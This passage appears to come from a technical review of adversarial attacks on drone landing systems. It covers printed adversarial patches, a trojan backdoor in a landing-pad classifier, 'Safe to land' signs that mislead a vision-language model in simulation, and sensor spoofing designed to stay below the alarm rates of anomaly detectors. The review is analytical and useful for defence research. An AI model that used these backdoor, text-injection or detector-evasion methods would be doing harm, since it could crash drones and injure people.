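Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the model's choice steers the drone and so changes the next image. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When they added a sign reading "Safe to land" to the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The group tested printed signs on a small ground vehicle but not on a drone, and newer models may respond differently.

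This attack does not work on an ordinary pad detector, which cannot follow written instructions. It could matter if delivery drones begin to use vision-language models to check their pads, as *See&Say* (2026) proposes. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that rejected a misleading rooftop sign in simulation because people were visible on the roof.

### A backdoor in a pad classifier

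An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and labeling them incorrectly. The network learns to connect the trigger with the wrong answer but still works normally on clean images, so ordinary testing may not reveal the fault.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested a trojan attack on a network that classifies landing-pad images. They extracted over 5,000 pad images from videos they had filmed from a custom-built aircraft, and trained the network on 60% of them. They added a trigger, a small chessboard pattern, to 30% of the training images (about 900). The network was VGG16, a standard image classifier, with new final layers and a 224 × 224 pixel input. It classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly, but only 73.3% of images with the trigger.

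The paper's abstract refers to DroNet, a navigation network that outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision, but the group trained a different network for the experiment. That network's reported total of 15,241,025 parameters exactly matches VGG16's convolutional layers plus one layer of 1,024 units and a single output. A network like that gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole image and does not locate the pad, so the experiment cannot show whether a trigger would shift a landing point.

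The fall in accuracy also leaves the strength of the attack unclear. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the network moves from the correct class to the attacker's class. Some triggered images may already belong to the attacker's class, and the network gets those right even when the backdoor works perfectly. If q is the share of such images and the network classifies all of them correctly, then

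success rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − q)

An accuracy of 0.733 implies a success rate of 27% if q is 0, 53% if q is one half, and 100% if q is 0.733. Ahmari and colleagues report neither q nor the success rate, so the backdoor could succeed anywhere from 27% to 100% of the time.

The paper also reports no comparison with a network trained only on clean images. Such a network might also make more errors on the triggered images, because the chessboard covers part of the scene. Without that comparison, it is uncertain how much of the 23-point drop came from the backdoor.

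The group added the triggers to the images in software and reports no printed or painted trigger and no flight under attack. A physical trigger, like a patch, would appear larger as the drone descended, and it might be too small to see from high up. But someone who controls the training data could include the trigger at many sizes, which the maker of a patch cannot do. This has not been tested on a real pad.

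### When a network reads the marker

Neural networks can also replace part of the fiducial-marker pipeline. In *DeepTag*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe a reader for new marker designs and existing families such as AprilTag and ArUco. One network finds each marker and its corners. The software corrects the perspective, and a second network locates the centre of every cell and reads its value. Conventional code still looks up the marker and calculates the pose.

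The marker reader calculates the pose from every cell centre, while older software uses only the four corners. Zhang and colleagues report that it is more accurate than hand-written detectors and finds markers in poor images where edge detection fails. Both advantages would help a landing drone, but the two networks also give an attacker new targets. A patch beside the marker might stop the first network from finding it, or make the second network misplace the cell centres and so distort the pose. A backdoor in either network could have similar effects. These possibilities are inferred from the design, and there seems to be no published test of them.

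The conventional steps still limit what an attacker can do. A patch that the first network mistakes for a marker would fail at the lookup unless the second network also read a valid code from it. To shift the pose smoothly, a patch would have to move many cell centres consistently, because random errors would not fit any single view of a flat square.

A photocopied marker would fool a system that identifies landing pads by their printed markers, so an attacker who wants to create a false pad has little reason to compute an adversarial patch.

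## Do printed adversarial patterns work when photographed from the air?

Researchers have photographed printed adversarial patches from above, but the patches were meant to fool detectors of vehicles and aircraft rather than landing pads. These tests are still the closest physical evidence for landing, because a landing attack would also involve a camera looking down on a flat pattern, colours changed by printing, and a pattern that covers few pixels when the camera is high. Some of the tests also used YOLO networks, the family that Schroder's group trained to find landing markers. However, most of these patches hide an object, whereas a false pad would be the greater concern for a landing drone. The cameras also mostly stayed at heights where a drone would only be starting to land.

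### Printed patches on full-size cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained a YOLO network to find cars from above and then computed patches to hide cars from it. They optimized the patches to lower the highest objectness score in the image, which is the network's confidence that a box contains an object. They printed two designs on coated paper: a sheet of about 1.2 × 0.8 m for a car's roof, and a set of three strips, each 3.2 m long, for the ground around the car. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m.

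In digital tests, every car has a score without the patch, s, and a score with it, s′. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the average fall as a share of the original score:

AORR = average over all cars of (s − s′) / s

Real videos with and without a patch never match frame by frame, so for printed patches the group used the objectness score ratio (OSR):

OSR = average score with the patch / average score without it

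A strong patch has a high AORR and a low OSR.

From 40 m, the roof patches gave OSRs between 0.20 and 0.34, while the strips gave 0.43 for one car and 0.75 for another. From 60 m, the roof patches gave 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 for three different cars. If a detector has a threshold of 0.5, an OSR of 0.75 would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.68 and the detector would still find the car, while an OSR of 0.20 would lower the score to 0.18 and hide the car.

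In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee ran similar digital tests and added a layout with only two strips, one on each side of the car. Three strips achieved an AORR of 85.5%, the roof patch 72.6% and the two side strips 67.4%. The paper's physical results come from the earlier work by Du's group, not a second printed test, and in them the roof patch beat the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken a pattern on the ground. If the same is true of landing pads, a pattern on the pad would work better than one beside it, but the printed comparison involved only two cars.

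By contrast, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found no video frame in which their printed patches worked. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), they put patches on a Jeep and along its route through a desert property. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 m) square. A drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 m).

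The same patches had worked digitally. On one set of aerial images, the larger patch reduced the detector's average precision from 0.45 to almost zero, while an unoptimised pattern of the same size reduced it to 0.27. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Close-up phone photographs of the prints caused many false detections, so the prints were not simply faulty.

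Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the problem. They had optimised one patch on satellite images in which it covered a square 48 m wide, then printed it 40 times smaller. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They used expectation over transformation, the many-views method, on only one patch. The method covered sizes from half to double, far short of a factor of 40, and did not help.

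Scaled-down tests have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that patches on or beside aircraft fooled detectors in proportionally scaled physical experiments. A later test with model vehicles, described below, had no successes within its intended range of heights.

### What an ordinary sheet would do

Some of a patch's effect may come from covering part of the car, which any sheet of paper would do. Researchers can measure how much by using a size-matched control, which is an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place.

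Random noise can produce most of the effect of an adversarial patch. Woo and Lee's detector had a mean average precision of 56% on clean images, 20% with random noise on the roof, and 6% with the adversarial patch. The drop from the noise was therefore 72% as large as the drop from the patch.

In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) added patches to drone photographs digitally, without printing them. The patches hid up to 80% of the objects that a YOLO network had previously found. For one version of the network, mean average precision fell from 0.66 to 0.40 with random noise and to 0.11 with the patch, so random noise alone caused nearly half as large a drop as the patch. Enlarging the patch from 20% to 30% of the object's bounding box raised the success rate from 41% to 78%.

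Du's group tested random patches only digitally, never in print. Random patches added to the roofs in the car-park photographs cut objectness by 51% on average. The printed adversarial patches cut it by 79%, 49% and 25% for the three cars there. The digital and physical figures come from different metrics, but some of the printed patches' apparent success could be due to covering the roof with any pattern at all.

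Sandesh Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared every simulated success rate with a size-matched control. They rendered a city from 19 to 63 m up, at angles from straight down to 70 degrees, and put a 2 m patch on each target vehicle. They optimised the patch on seven vehicles and tested it on three others, in 2,534 views. An attack could succeed only if the model had found the vehicle without the patch. They then calculated

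net success = success rate of the patch − success rate of the control

The control was an ordinary cargo marking. The group attacked eleven models, four of them detectors and seven of them segmentation models, which label every pixel. One segmentation model, CLIPSeg, looks for whatever a text prompt describes. The group gave it three prompts, making thirteen model setups in all. They optimised the patch using the internal parameters of one detector, RetinaNet, and one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0. They used the other models to test whether the patch also worked on networks it was not designed for.

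| Victims | Patch success | Control success | Net success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four detectors | 2.9–5.3% | 1.1–4.9% | 0.4–1.8 |
| Six segmentation models without prompts | 1.7–76.8% | 0–17.3% | 1.7–59.6 |
| CLIPSeg, two prompts | 42.1–43.3% | 32.6–37.0% | 5.1–10.6 |

With the third prompt, CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a patch, so there was nothing to attack. The highest net success, 59.6 points, was against a model that found only 27% of the vehicles in clean images. The next highest was 18.1 points.

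A network that draws a box around a landing pad is most like the four detectors, on which the patch had little more effect than the cargo marking. But that patch had to work on every vehicle and from every view. When Sandesh Shrestha's group fitted a patch to a single image, without printing limits, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the patch covered, compared with 6.5% for a patch made for all the vehicles. An attack on a single landing pad would probably fall between these two cases.

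### Colours and blur

The usual penalty for unprintable colours relies on a standard list of printable ones. Sandesh Shrestha's group instead measured their own printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, which came out 46% less vivid on average. They then optimised one patch with a generic set of screen colours and another with only the colours the printer had produced. The seventeen other recorded settings were identical, and the group repeated each optimisation three times.

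The duller patch did worse against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors, but better against three of the six other segmentation models. Tests on eleven more patches ruled out the number of colours and their vividness as explanations. Three palettes that were alike in both respects but had different hues gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The choice of hues clearly matters, but the group could not explain why.

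The complete set of realism limits, which restricted fine detail and colour and required the patch to resemble an ordinary cargo design, had a clearer effect. It reduced the success rate of a 1.2 m patch against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

Smoother patterns lose less in printing, and up to a point they also work better digitally. Woo and Lee's three-strip design had an AORR of 33% with no penalty for abrupt colour changes and 81% with a moderate one. An excessive penalty made the pattern almost uniform, which lowered the AORR to 47%.

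*Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) describes a patch designed to withstand colour shift and motion blur. Software takes the patch's colours from the surroundings, discards those outside a standard printer's range and filters out fine texture. During training it also blurs the patch in random directions. As the simulated blur increased from 1 to 8 pixels, the success rate fell from 88% to 42% for an ordinary patch and from 88% to 62% for the new one. The researchers did not print either patch, so the resistance to colour shift is a prediction.

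Motion blur may hinder an attacker less during landing, because the drone slows down. A drone drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves 5 mm during a 0.01-second exposure, which blurs the image by one pixel at a ground sample distance of 5 mm.

### How much detail reaches the camera

Even a perfectly printed pattern loses its fine texture if the camera is too far away. Suppose that a patch is s metres wide and has R texels along each side, where a texel is one cell of the pattern. Each texel is s / R metres wide. If the ground sample distance is g metres per pixel, the number of texels across one pixel is

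ρ = g / (s / R) = R·g / s

Sandesh Shrestha's group used R = 256, s = 2 m and g = 0.056 m per pixel, which corresponds to a height of about 40 m with their simulated camera. This gives

ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.17

The patch is only 36 pixels wide in the image. Each pixel blends about seven texels in each direction, or roughly 51 in all, so the fine texture disappears.

For a drone close to its pad, g might be 0.005 m per pixel:

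ρ = 256 × 0.005 / 2 = 0.64

Each texel now spans about 1.6 pixels, so the texture is still visible in the image. The limit is one pixel per texel (ρ = 1), because a camera needs at least two pixels to record each repeat of a pattern. The finest pattern a patch can hold alternates between light and dark texels, so it repeats every two texels. With the simulated camera, a 2 m patch reaches this limit at a height of about 5.6 m.

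Adding more texels does not help the attacker, because a larger R only increases ρ. The camera still records only s / g pixels across the patch. A smaller patch is at a disadvantage because it covers fewer pixels. A 0.5 m patch with the same 256 texels would have a ρ of 2.56 even at 0.005 m per pixel. A runway seen from kilometres away has a far larger g.

The simulation partly supports this reasoning. From nearly straight above, the patch's success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m and only 4% at 50 to 63 m. But against the detector RetinaNet, the patch did about as well as the control at every height, so visible texture does not guarantee a successful attack. The simulation also did not go below 19 m, so it did not cover the last part of a landing. In the close-range phone photographs by Hartnett's group, the patches that failed from the air caused false detections,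 which gives some indication of what could happen at lower heights.

### A printed test with no successes in range

Sandesh Shrestha's group also printed their patch and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A nearby model can span as many pixels as a distant full-size vehicle, so it can stand in for one seen from the air. The group took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the patch and one without, and ran RetinaNet on them. In the 21 pairs that corresponded to heights within the simulated range, RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the patch.

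Zero successes do not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of 21 failures is (1 − p)^21. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

In the paper's simulation, the success rate from nearly straight above was 0.121. This is below the bound, so the test does not exclude it. If that were the true rate, 21 failures in a row would occur 6.7% of the time. Three more failures would have lowered the bound to 0.117 and excluded the simulated rate.

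The actual uncertainty is larger because the 21 pairs came from seven camera poses and so were not independent. Counting each pose once would raise the bound to about 0.35. The paper also does not identify the model that produced the 0.121. It was probably not RetinaNet, because the attack's simulated success rate did not exceed 0.11 against any detector at any angle. RetinaNet's overall simulated rate was 0.051, and a printed patch that worked equally well would still fail on all 21 pairs about a third of the time.

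The patch succeeded once, in a photograph the group excluded because it corresponded to a height below the simulated range. RetinaNet's score for the vehicle fell from 0.57 to 0.36. This is consistent with patches working better at close range, but a single photograph is very weak evidence. The group photographed model vehicles indoors and on a driveway, and warns against applying the 0.133 bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

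### Why the results disagree

| Printed test | Vehicles | Camera height | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Full-size cars | 40 m and 60 m | YOLOv3 | Average scores fell by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Full-size Jeep | Mostly 122 m | Faster R-CNN | No frame in which a patch worked |
| Sandesh Shrestha's group | Die-cast models | Equivalent to 21–49 m | RetinaNet | No successes in 21 pairs |

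Height probably explains part of the failure in the desert. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2 m patch seen from 122 m would be about 10 pixels wide. But height cannot explain why the patches on model vehicles failed, because their equivalent heights were similar to or lower than those at which Du's group succeeded.

The detectors and the preparation also differed. Du's group optimised each patch on photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, at roughly its printed size, and tested it on the network they had optimised it against. Hartnett's group optimised theirs on other image collections, at the wrong scale. The patch on the model vehicles had to work on many vehicles and against two networks. An attacker who could photograph the landing site and obtain the drone's software would be in a position most like that of Du's group.

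The studies also define success differently. Du's group measured how far the average score fell, while Sandesh Shrestha's group counted only vehicles that the detector lost. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 looks substantial by the first measure but counts as a failed attack by the second.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Woo and Lee added simulated weather to the training of their roof patch, its AORR fell from 73% to 54%, and they concluded that weather training does not help. But the detector's mean average precision also fell, from 6.0% to 4.1%, which means the patch trained with weather damaged detection more. The same reversal happened with both strip layouts. For a landing drone, a lower score matters only if the drone loses its pad, or accepts a false one, for long enough to change its flight.

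## When does a perception error become a failed landing?

A landing drone's software combines measurements of the pad from many images, discards some of those measurements, and stops the descent if the pad stays out of view for too long. Most brief errors therefore have little effect on where the drone lands. An error that persists and is consistent with the drone's motion can get past these safeguards and move the landing point.

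When Springer and Kyas landed a drone on genuine markers, it coped with frequent brief flips in a marker's apparent tilt. But it overshot the pad every time with a system whose position estimates seemed to vary with the viewing angle.

### Why one wrong frame rarely matters

PX4 passes its infrared beacon measurements through Kalman filters, which blend each new measurement with an estimate based on earlier ones. A simplified filter works like this:

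new estimate = old estimate + K · (measurement − old estimate)

The gain K sets how far one measurement can move the estimate. If K is 0.1, a single frame that puts the pad 1 m to one side of its true position shifts the estimate by 10 cm. Each correct frame then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten more frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second, the error is 3.5 cm. The drone would hardly move in that time. If every frame instead has the same 1 m error, the estimate is 90 cm off after 22 frames.

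PX4's filters can also reject measurements that are too far from the estimate. When they do, the software publishes no pad position, so a long run of rejections should trigger the same timeout as losing sight of the pad. ArduPilot has an optional limit on sideways distance from the pad, and a drone beyond that limit does not start its descent. A pilot who repositions the drone by hand also cancels the precision landing, unless the operator has changed that setting.

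Most of these rules deal with missing or erratic measurements. If the detector finds a false pad in every frame, the timeout never starts. ArduPilot also lets the measured pad position override the satellite-based landing point during the final approach, so a disagreement between the two does not by itself stop the landing.

The software also cannot treat every lost marker as a sign of trouble. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues flew a DJI Mini 4 Pro over a 30 cm recursive marker, the design that contains many small copies of itself. The software detected nothing for the first 125 frames, while the drone sat on the pad, too close for the camera to make out the pattern. It found the marker at frame 130, just after takeoff. Because losing the marker near touchdown is normal, both autopilots keep descending if they lose it below a minimum height. Any sideways error that remains at that height may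 go uncorrected.

### How a steady error steers the drone

Let x be the drone's true sideways offset from the pad and b a constant error in the measurement. The software computes

r = x + b

and steers the drone until r is zero, which happens when x = −b. If b is 0.5 m, the drone comes down half a metre from the pad while its software reports perfect alignment. A marker of the wrong size, by contrast, causes no sideways error once the drone is directly above it.

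An outlier check might reject a sudden 0.5 m error but accept one that builds up gradually. Suppose the simplified filter rejects any measurement more than 0.3 m from its estimate, and the false pad position drifts by 1 cm per frame. The estimate follows the drift, and the gap between each measurement and the estimate levels off at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 m. After 100 frames, or five seconds, the measurements are 1 m off and the filter has accepted every one.

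*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) considers a similar attacker, though not one who targets cameras or landing. The attacker uses a compromised sensor driver to add a small bias that changes over time, and the drone's estimator gradually incorporates it into its estimates. The attacker can also add short, irregular delays to the control loop.

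In May 2021, a persistent timing error made NASA's Ingenuity helicopter swing widely during its sixth flight on Mars, without any attacker. About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault in the navigation camera's image pipeline lost one image. According to NASA, the more important effect was that all later images arrived with inaccurate timestamps. The navigation software then kept correcting for errors that did not exist. Ingenuity still landed safely, within 16 feet (5 m) of its target, as PetaPixel's *NASA’s Mars Ingenuity Drone Almost Crashed Due to Camera Glitch* (2021) reports.

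A false pad can also corrupt the drone's estimate of its own motion. If PX4's setting for stationary pads is on (it is off by default), the software treats any apparent movement of the pad as movement of the drone in the opposite direction. A patch that shifts the pad's image by a constant number of pixels would cause such movement, because the false landing point slides towards the real pad as the drone descends. A slide from 0.5 m away to 5 cm away over nine seconds would add an average of 5 cm/s of false motion to the estimate.

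### An attack that follows the drone's dynamics

The most detailed study of a stealthy attack on landing, *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* by Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, is a simulation. In it, a quadcopter follows a moving ground vehicle with an ArUco marker on it and, in a separate task, lands on the marker. To land, the drone climbs until the marker is in view, flies toward it and switches to a landing mode once it is near enough. The drone estimates its position and motion from satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

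In this digital attack, the attacker can read the camera images and sensor measurements and replace them before they reach the controller, for example through a weakness in the drone's internal network. A printed pattern alone could not do this. The attacker also needs a mathematical model of how the drone flies.

The drone has an anomaly detector, which is software that raises an alarm when sensor readings disagree with each other or with the expected motion. Let p_FA be the probability of an alarm in normal flight and p_TD the probability of an alarm during an attack. Khazraei and colleagues define two levels of stealth:

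- An attack is strictly stealthy if p_TD ≤ p_FA for every possible detector, at every moment.
- An attack is ε-stealthy if p_TD ≤ p_FA + ε for every possible detector, at every moment.

If a detector has a false-alarm probability of 1% and ε is 0.5%, it can raise an alarm at most 1.5% of the time during an ε-stealthy attack. This limit applies to every detector that relies on the data under attack. A separate sensor that the attacker can't reach could still expose the deception.

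The attack is α-effective if the marker is at least α metres from the camera at some point. If this definition is taken literally, a drone hovering 3 m above its marker would meet it for α = 1 without any attack. The results make more sense as deviations from the drone's normal path, which the simulations measured.

The attack can be pictured with two drones, one real and one imaginary. The real drone's state x is twelve numbers giving its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. The imaginary drone's state is x − s, where s is the false deviation. The attacker makes the sensor readings and camera images match the imaginary drone, so the controller steers that one correctly towards the marker. The real drone receives the same motor commands but starts from a slightly different state, and drifts away.

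The deviation has to grow as it would between two real drones. If f is the flight model, u the motor commands and x̂ the attacker's estimate of the real state, then

s(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) − f(x̂(t) − s(t), u(t))

The attacker begins with a small deviation, which in the main simulations was 0.01 in the roll angle, presumably in radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Tilting a hovering drone by this much changes its sideways acceleration by about 9.81 × 0.01 = 0.1 m/s². The controller never corrects the difference because it has no accurate information about the real drone. Ignoring air resistance, the two drones would be 5 cm apart after one second and 1 m apart after 4.5 seconds.

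The attacker then falsifies the ordinary sensors. If h is the function that converts a state into sensor readings and y is the real reading, the false one is

y_false = y + h(x̂ − s) − h(x̂)

This changes the reading by the difference between the two drones and keeps the sensor's real noise, so the result does not look unnaturally smooth.

Next comes the marker's position relative to the camera. With P̂ as the marker's estimated position on the ground, p̂ as the real drone's estimated position, s_p as the position part of the deviation, and R as the rotation from ground to camera coordinates,

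P_false = R(x̂ − s) · (P̂ − (p̂ − s_p))

If P_false has the components X, Y and Z, the focal length is f_c and the marker's real side length is l, then the false marker belongs at these pixel coordinates, with this side length in pixels:

position = (f_c · X / Z, f_c · Y / Z)

side length = f_c · l / Z

Suppose the real drone is level, 10 m up and 1 m to the right of a 0.5 m marker, while the imaginary drone is level at the same height, directly above the marker. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the real image shows the marker 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels left of centre. The false image shows it at the same width, but in the centre. If the imaginary drone were 9 m up instead, the marker in the false image would have to be 56 pixels wide.

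Khazraei and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a picture of a similar background. Their software made these images by moving and resizing the vehicle and marker within that picture. They suggest that a generative neural network could produce the images instead.

### What happened in simulation

The simulations used PX4 and the Gazebo robotics simulator, with a downward-facing 1,280 × 720 pixel camera. In the tracking task, the attack moved the drone 3 m off its normal path before the ground vehicle left the camera's view and the group stopped the attack. In the landing task, the drone was 1 m from the marker when the vehicle left the camera's view.

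The 1 m figure is therefore not a measured landing error, and the paper gives no distance at touchdown. The drone might have landed farther away if the attack had continued. Khazraei and colleagues note that the attacker could locate the vehicle with a separate satellite receiver, and so keep producing false images after the real marker was out of view. The deviation was probably smaller in the landing task because the drone was lower, and a camera covers less ground as it descends.

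The group tested two anomaly detectors. The first, a chi-squared detector, compares each measurement with the value the drone's estimator predicted, weights the differences and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The second is a neural network that processes sequences of readings. Both had a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over ten runs of each task, the average alarm rate during the attack was about 1% for both, almost the same as without an attack.

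These results agree with the theory but do not prove ε-stealthiness, which would have to hold for every detector. A 1% rate is also lenient. At 20 checks per second, it produces a false alarm about every five seconds, so an operator could hardly abort a landing over a single alarm. A practical system would have to count alarms over time, and it could then detect small increases in the rate that a single check would miss.

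### Why falsifying the images alone is easier to detect

When the attacker changes only the images, the inertial sensors and satellite receiver still measure the drone's real motion. They show the drone moving away while the marker stays in the centre of the image. Both detectors usually detected this mismatch once the deviation reached 0.4 m.

The paper has two tables of results for this case, one captioned as landing and the other as tracking, but the text cites them the other way round. The columns below follow the captions.

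| Deviation | "Landing" set, chi-squared | "Landing" set, neural network | "Tracking" set, chi-squared | "Tracking" set, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | – | – | 17% | 17% |
| 0.2 m | 1% | 5% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3 m | – | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0.4 m | 79% | 42% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.5 m | – | – | 81% | 67% |
| 0.6 m | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | – | – |

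The confusion matters little for a 0.4 m shift, where the chi-squared detector raised an alarm in either 65% or 79% of checks. It matters more for a 0.2 m shift, where the rate was either 33% or 1%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. A 0.2 m shift is about the average error in Springer's ordinary landings, but it could still put a drone partly off a small pad.

A displaced paper marker also affects only the camera, but these results do not mean that an anomaly detector would notice it. The marker is a real object, so its image changes exactly as the drone's measured motion predicts. To detect the displacement, the drone would need independent knowledge of where the pad should be. An adversarial patch that shifts the detected pad is easier to detect if the false landing point moves across the ground during the descent.

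### Small errors need more time

An attacker with access to both images and sensors still has to choose the size of the initial deviation. A large one takes effect quickly but causes a sudden mismatch that a detector can find. In the landing task, initial deviations of 0.001 and 0.01 left the alarm rate at about 1%. At 0.1, it rose to 55% for the chi-squared detector and 79% for the neural network. In the tracking task, the rates at 0.1 were 26% and 55%, respectively.

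The same rough calculation for a hovering drone gives the cost in time. If the whole initial deviation is in the roll angle, the time needed to move the drone a distance α is

t = √(2α / (g · s₀))

where g is 9.81 m/s² and s₀ is the initial deviation in radians. To move the drone 1 m takes about 14 seconds with an initial deviation of 0.001, 4.5 seconds with 0.01 and 1.4 seconds with 0.1. A descent from 10 m at 1 m/s lasts ten seconds, during which the smallest of these deviations would move the drone about half a metre. A short landing leaves the attacker less room to be cautious than a long tracking flight does.

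### Real drones pulled off course by an umbrella

Printed patterns have steered commercial drones in flight, but the drones were tracking a target, not landing. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a chosen person. The drone uses a neural network to draw a box around the person in every frame, then moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attacker holds up an umbrella with a pattern that makes the network draw a smaller box on part of the umbrella. The drone's software treats the smaller box as a person farther away, so the drone flies closer.

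The camera geometry determines where it stops. Suppose that the drone starts at a distance d₀ from a person of height s_h, and the umbrella has a width s_u. If the false box is a fraction r as wide as the umbrella, the box returns to its original size at the distance

d = r · (s_u / s_h) · d₀

The paper defines r as a ratio of areas, but its derivation uses lengths, so this example does too. If the person is 1.7 m tall, the umbrella is 1.2 m wide and the box covers half its width, a drone that starts 12 m away stops at about 4.2 m. For the drone to come within 0.5 m, the box would have to shrink to 6% of the umbrella's width.

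Xie and colleagues therefore designed some patterns to produce a smaller box as the drone approaches. Their software simulates successively shorter distances, renders the curved umbrella at each one and optimises a single pattern for all of them. It also varies the viewing angle, lighting and colours, as the expectation over transformation method does. An attack on a landing drone would similarly have to work across a range of distances.

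The researchers tested these patterns on their own drone with full knowledge of the tracking network. For safety, a person carried the drone along the ground, moving it forwards until the box regained its original size. Ordinary patterns never brought the drone within 0.5 m, while both progressive patterns did so from all seven starting distances. All the patterns brought the drone within 9 m every time, but the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m, so some trials began within that limit.

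The group then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never within 0.5 m. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow from about 2 m. They came within 0.5 m, close enough for the attacker to hit them with the umbrella, in 60% and 80% of flights, respectively. With only ten flights per drone, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

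Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack some of the checks in the Mini 4 Pro's tracking software. Geometry may also contribute. In the example, a drone that starts 2 m away comes within 0.5 m if the box shrinks to 35% of the umbrella's width, but from 12 m the box has to shrink to 6%.

The only one of the group's umbrellas that worked on the commercial drones had a pattern resembling a small standing person and was not one of the progressive designs. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, which suggests that the pattern mattered, not just the covering. Bell's *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* reports that the team disclosed the weakness to DJI and HoverAir.

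A consistent attack was also harder to detect here. A defence called PercepGuard checks whether a box behaves like the object it is supposed to contain. In tests on recorded video, it raised alarms in 61% of cases with the ordinary patterns, but only 3% when the group optimised the patterns to produce boxes with a person's proportions. Another defence, VOGUES, also checks body posture. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%, but a harmless umbrella set it off 66% of the time, so it would be hard to use in practice.

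The consequences for landing are limited because a landing drone is supposed to reach its pad, so drawing it closer is not a failure in itself. To make the landing fail, a false box would have to shift the drone sideways or distort its height estimate enough to cause a hard landing. A rangefinder could prevent the hard landing.

### False motion for drones that map visually

Some drones, especially indoors, have no satellite signal and work out their position from camera images alone. Visual simultaneous localisation and mapping (visual SLAM) picks out distinctive points in the scene, follows them from frame to frame and calculates how the camera must have moved. The calculation assumes most of the scene is stationary.

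Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*, exploited this assumption by projecting videos of high-contrast patterns that drifted steadily in one direction. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source program, registered the drift as camera movement. When a real camera stood still 0.8 m from the screen, its computed position moved by as much as 252 m in 30 seconds.

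The pattern had to supply points that the software could follow. A checkerboard failed because the program's corner detector found no corners in it, and ORB-SLAM3 did not start in the real-camera tests. The screen also had to fill much of the view. In simulation, the best-performing noise pattern shifted the position by 81 m when the screen filled 54% of the view. At 46%, the shift reached only 13 m before the software lost track of the scene.

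Ebine's group then simulated a drone flying through a warehouse towards a large screen. The pattern moved downwards, so the software computed that the drone was rising, and the controller made it descend. The paper reports a downward deviation of about 70 m in its results and about 60 m in its conclusion. Both figures put the drone far below the floor it took off from, so the simulation apparently did not model the impact. A real drone at the planned height of 3 m would have crashed long before.

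This experiment concerned navigation and used a very simple flight model. The group did not fly a real drone under attack, and it notes that commercial drones may combine the camera with other sensors. The attack could still affect indoor landings, because both PX4 and ArduPilot need a valid position estimate before they can make a precision landing. A drone with a false position might never reach the area where it could see its pad.

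### Has a physical pattern spoiled a real landing?

As of December 2026, no published flight test appears to show a printed, painted or projected pattern making a drone miss its landing. The closed-loop landing attacks took place in simulation, including the falsified images and sensor data described by Khazraei's group and the misleading rooftop signs tested by Burbano's group. Ahmari's backdoor experiment used real images of landing pads, but no drone flew under attack.

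The published flight closest to deliberate steering involved a drone that follows people. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues extended their earlier work on recorded images to flights with two real drones in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). The target was a very small quadcopter whose network estimates a person's position from 160 × 96 pixel images. The attacking drone carried two printed patches, one on each side, and could turn to show either one.

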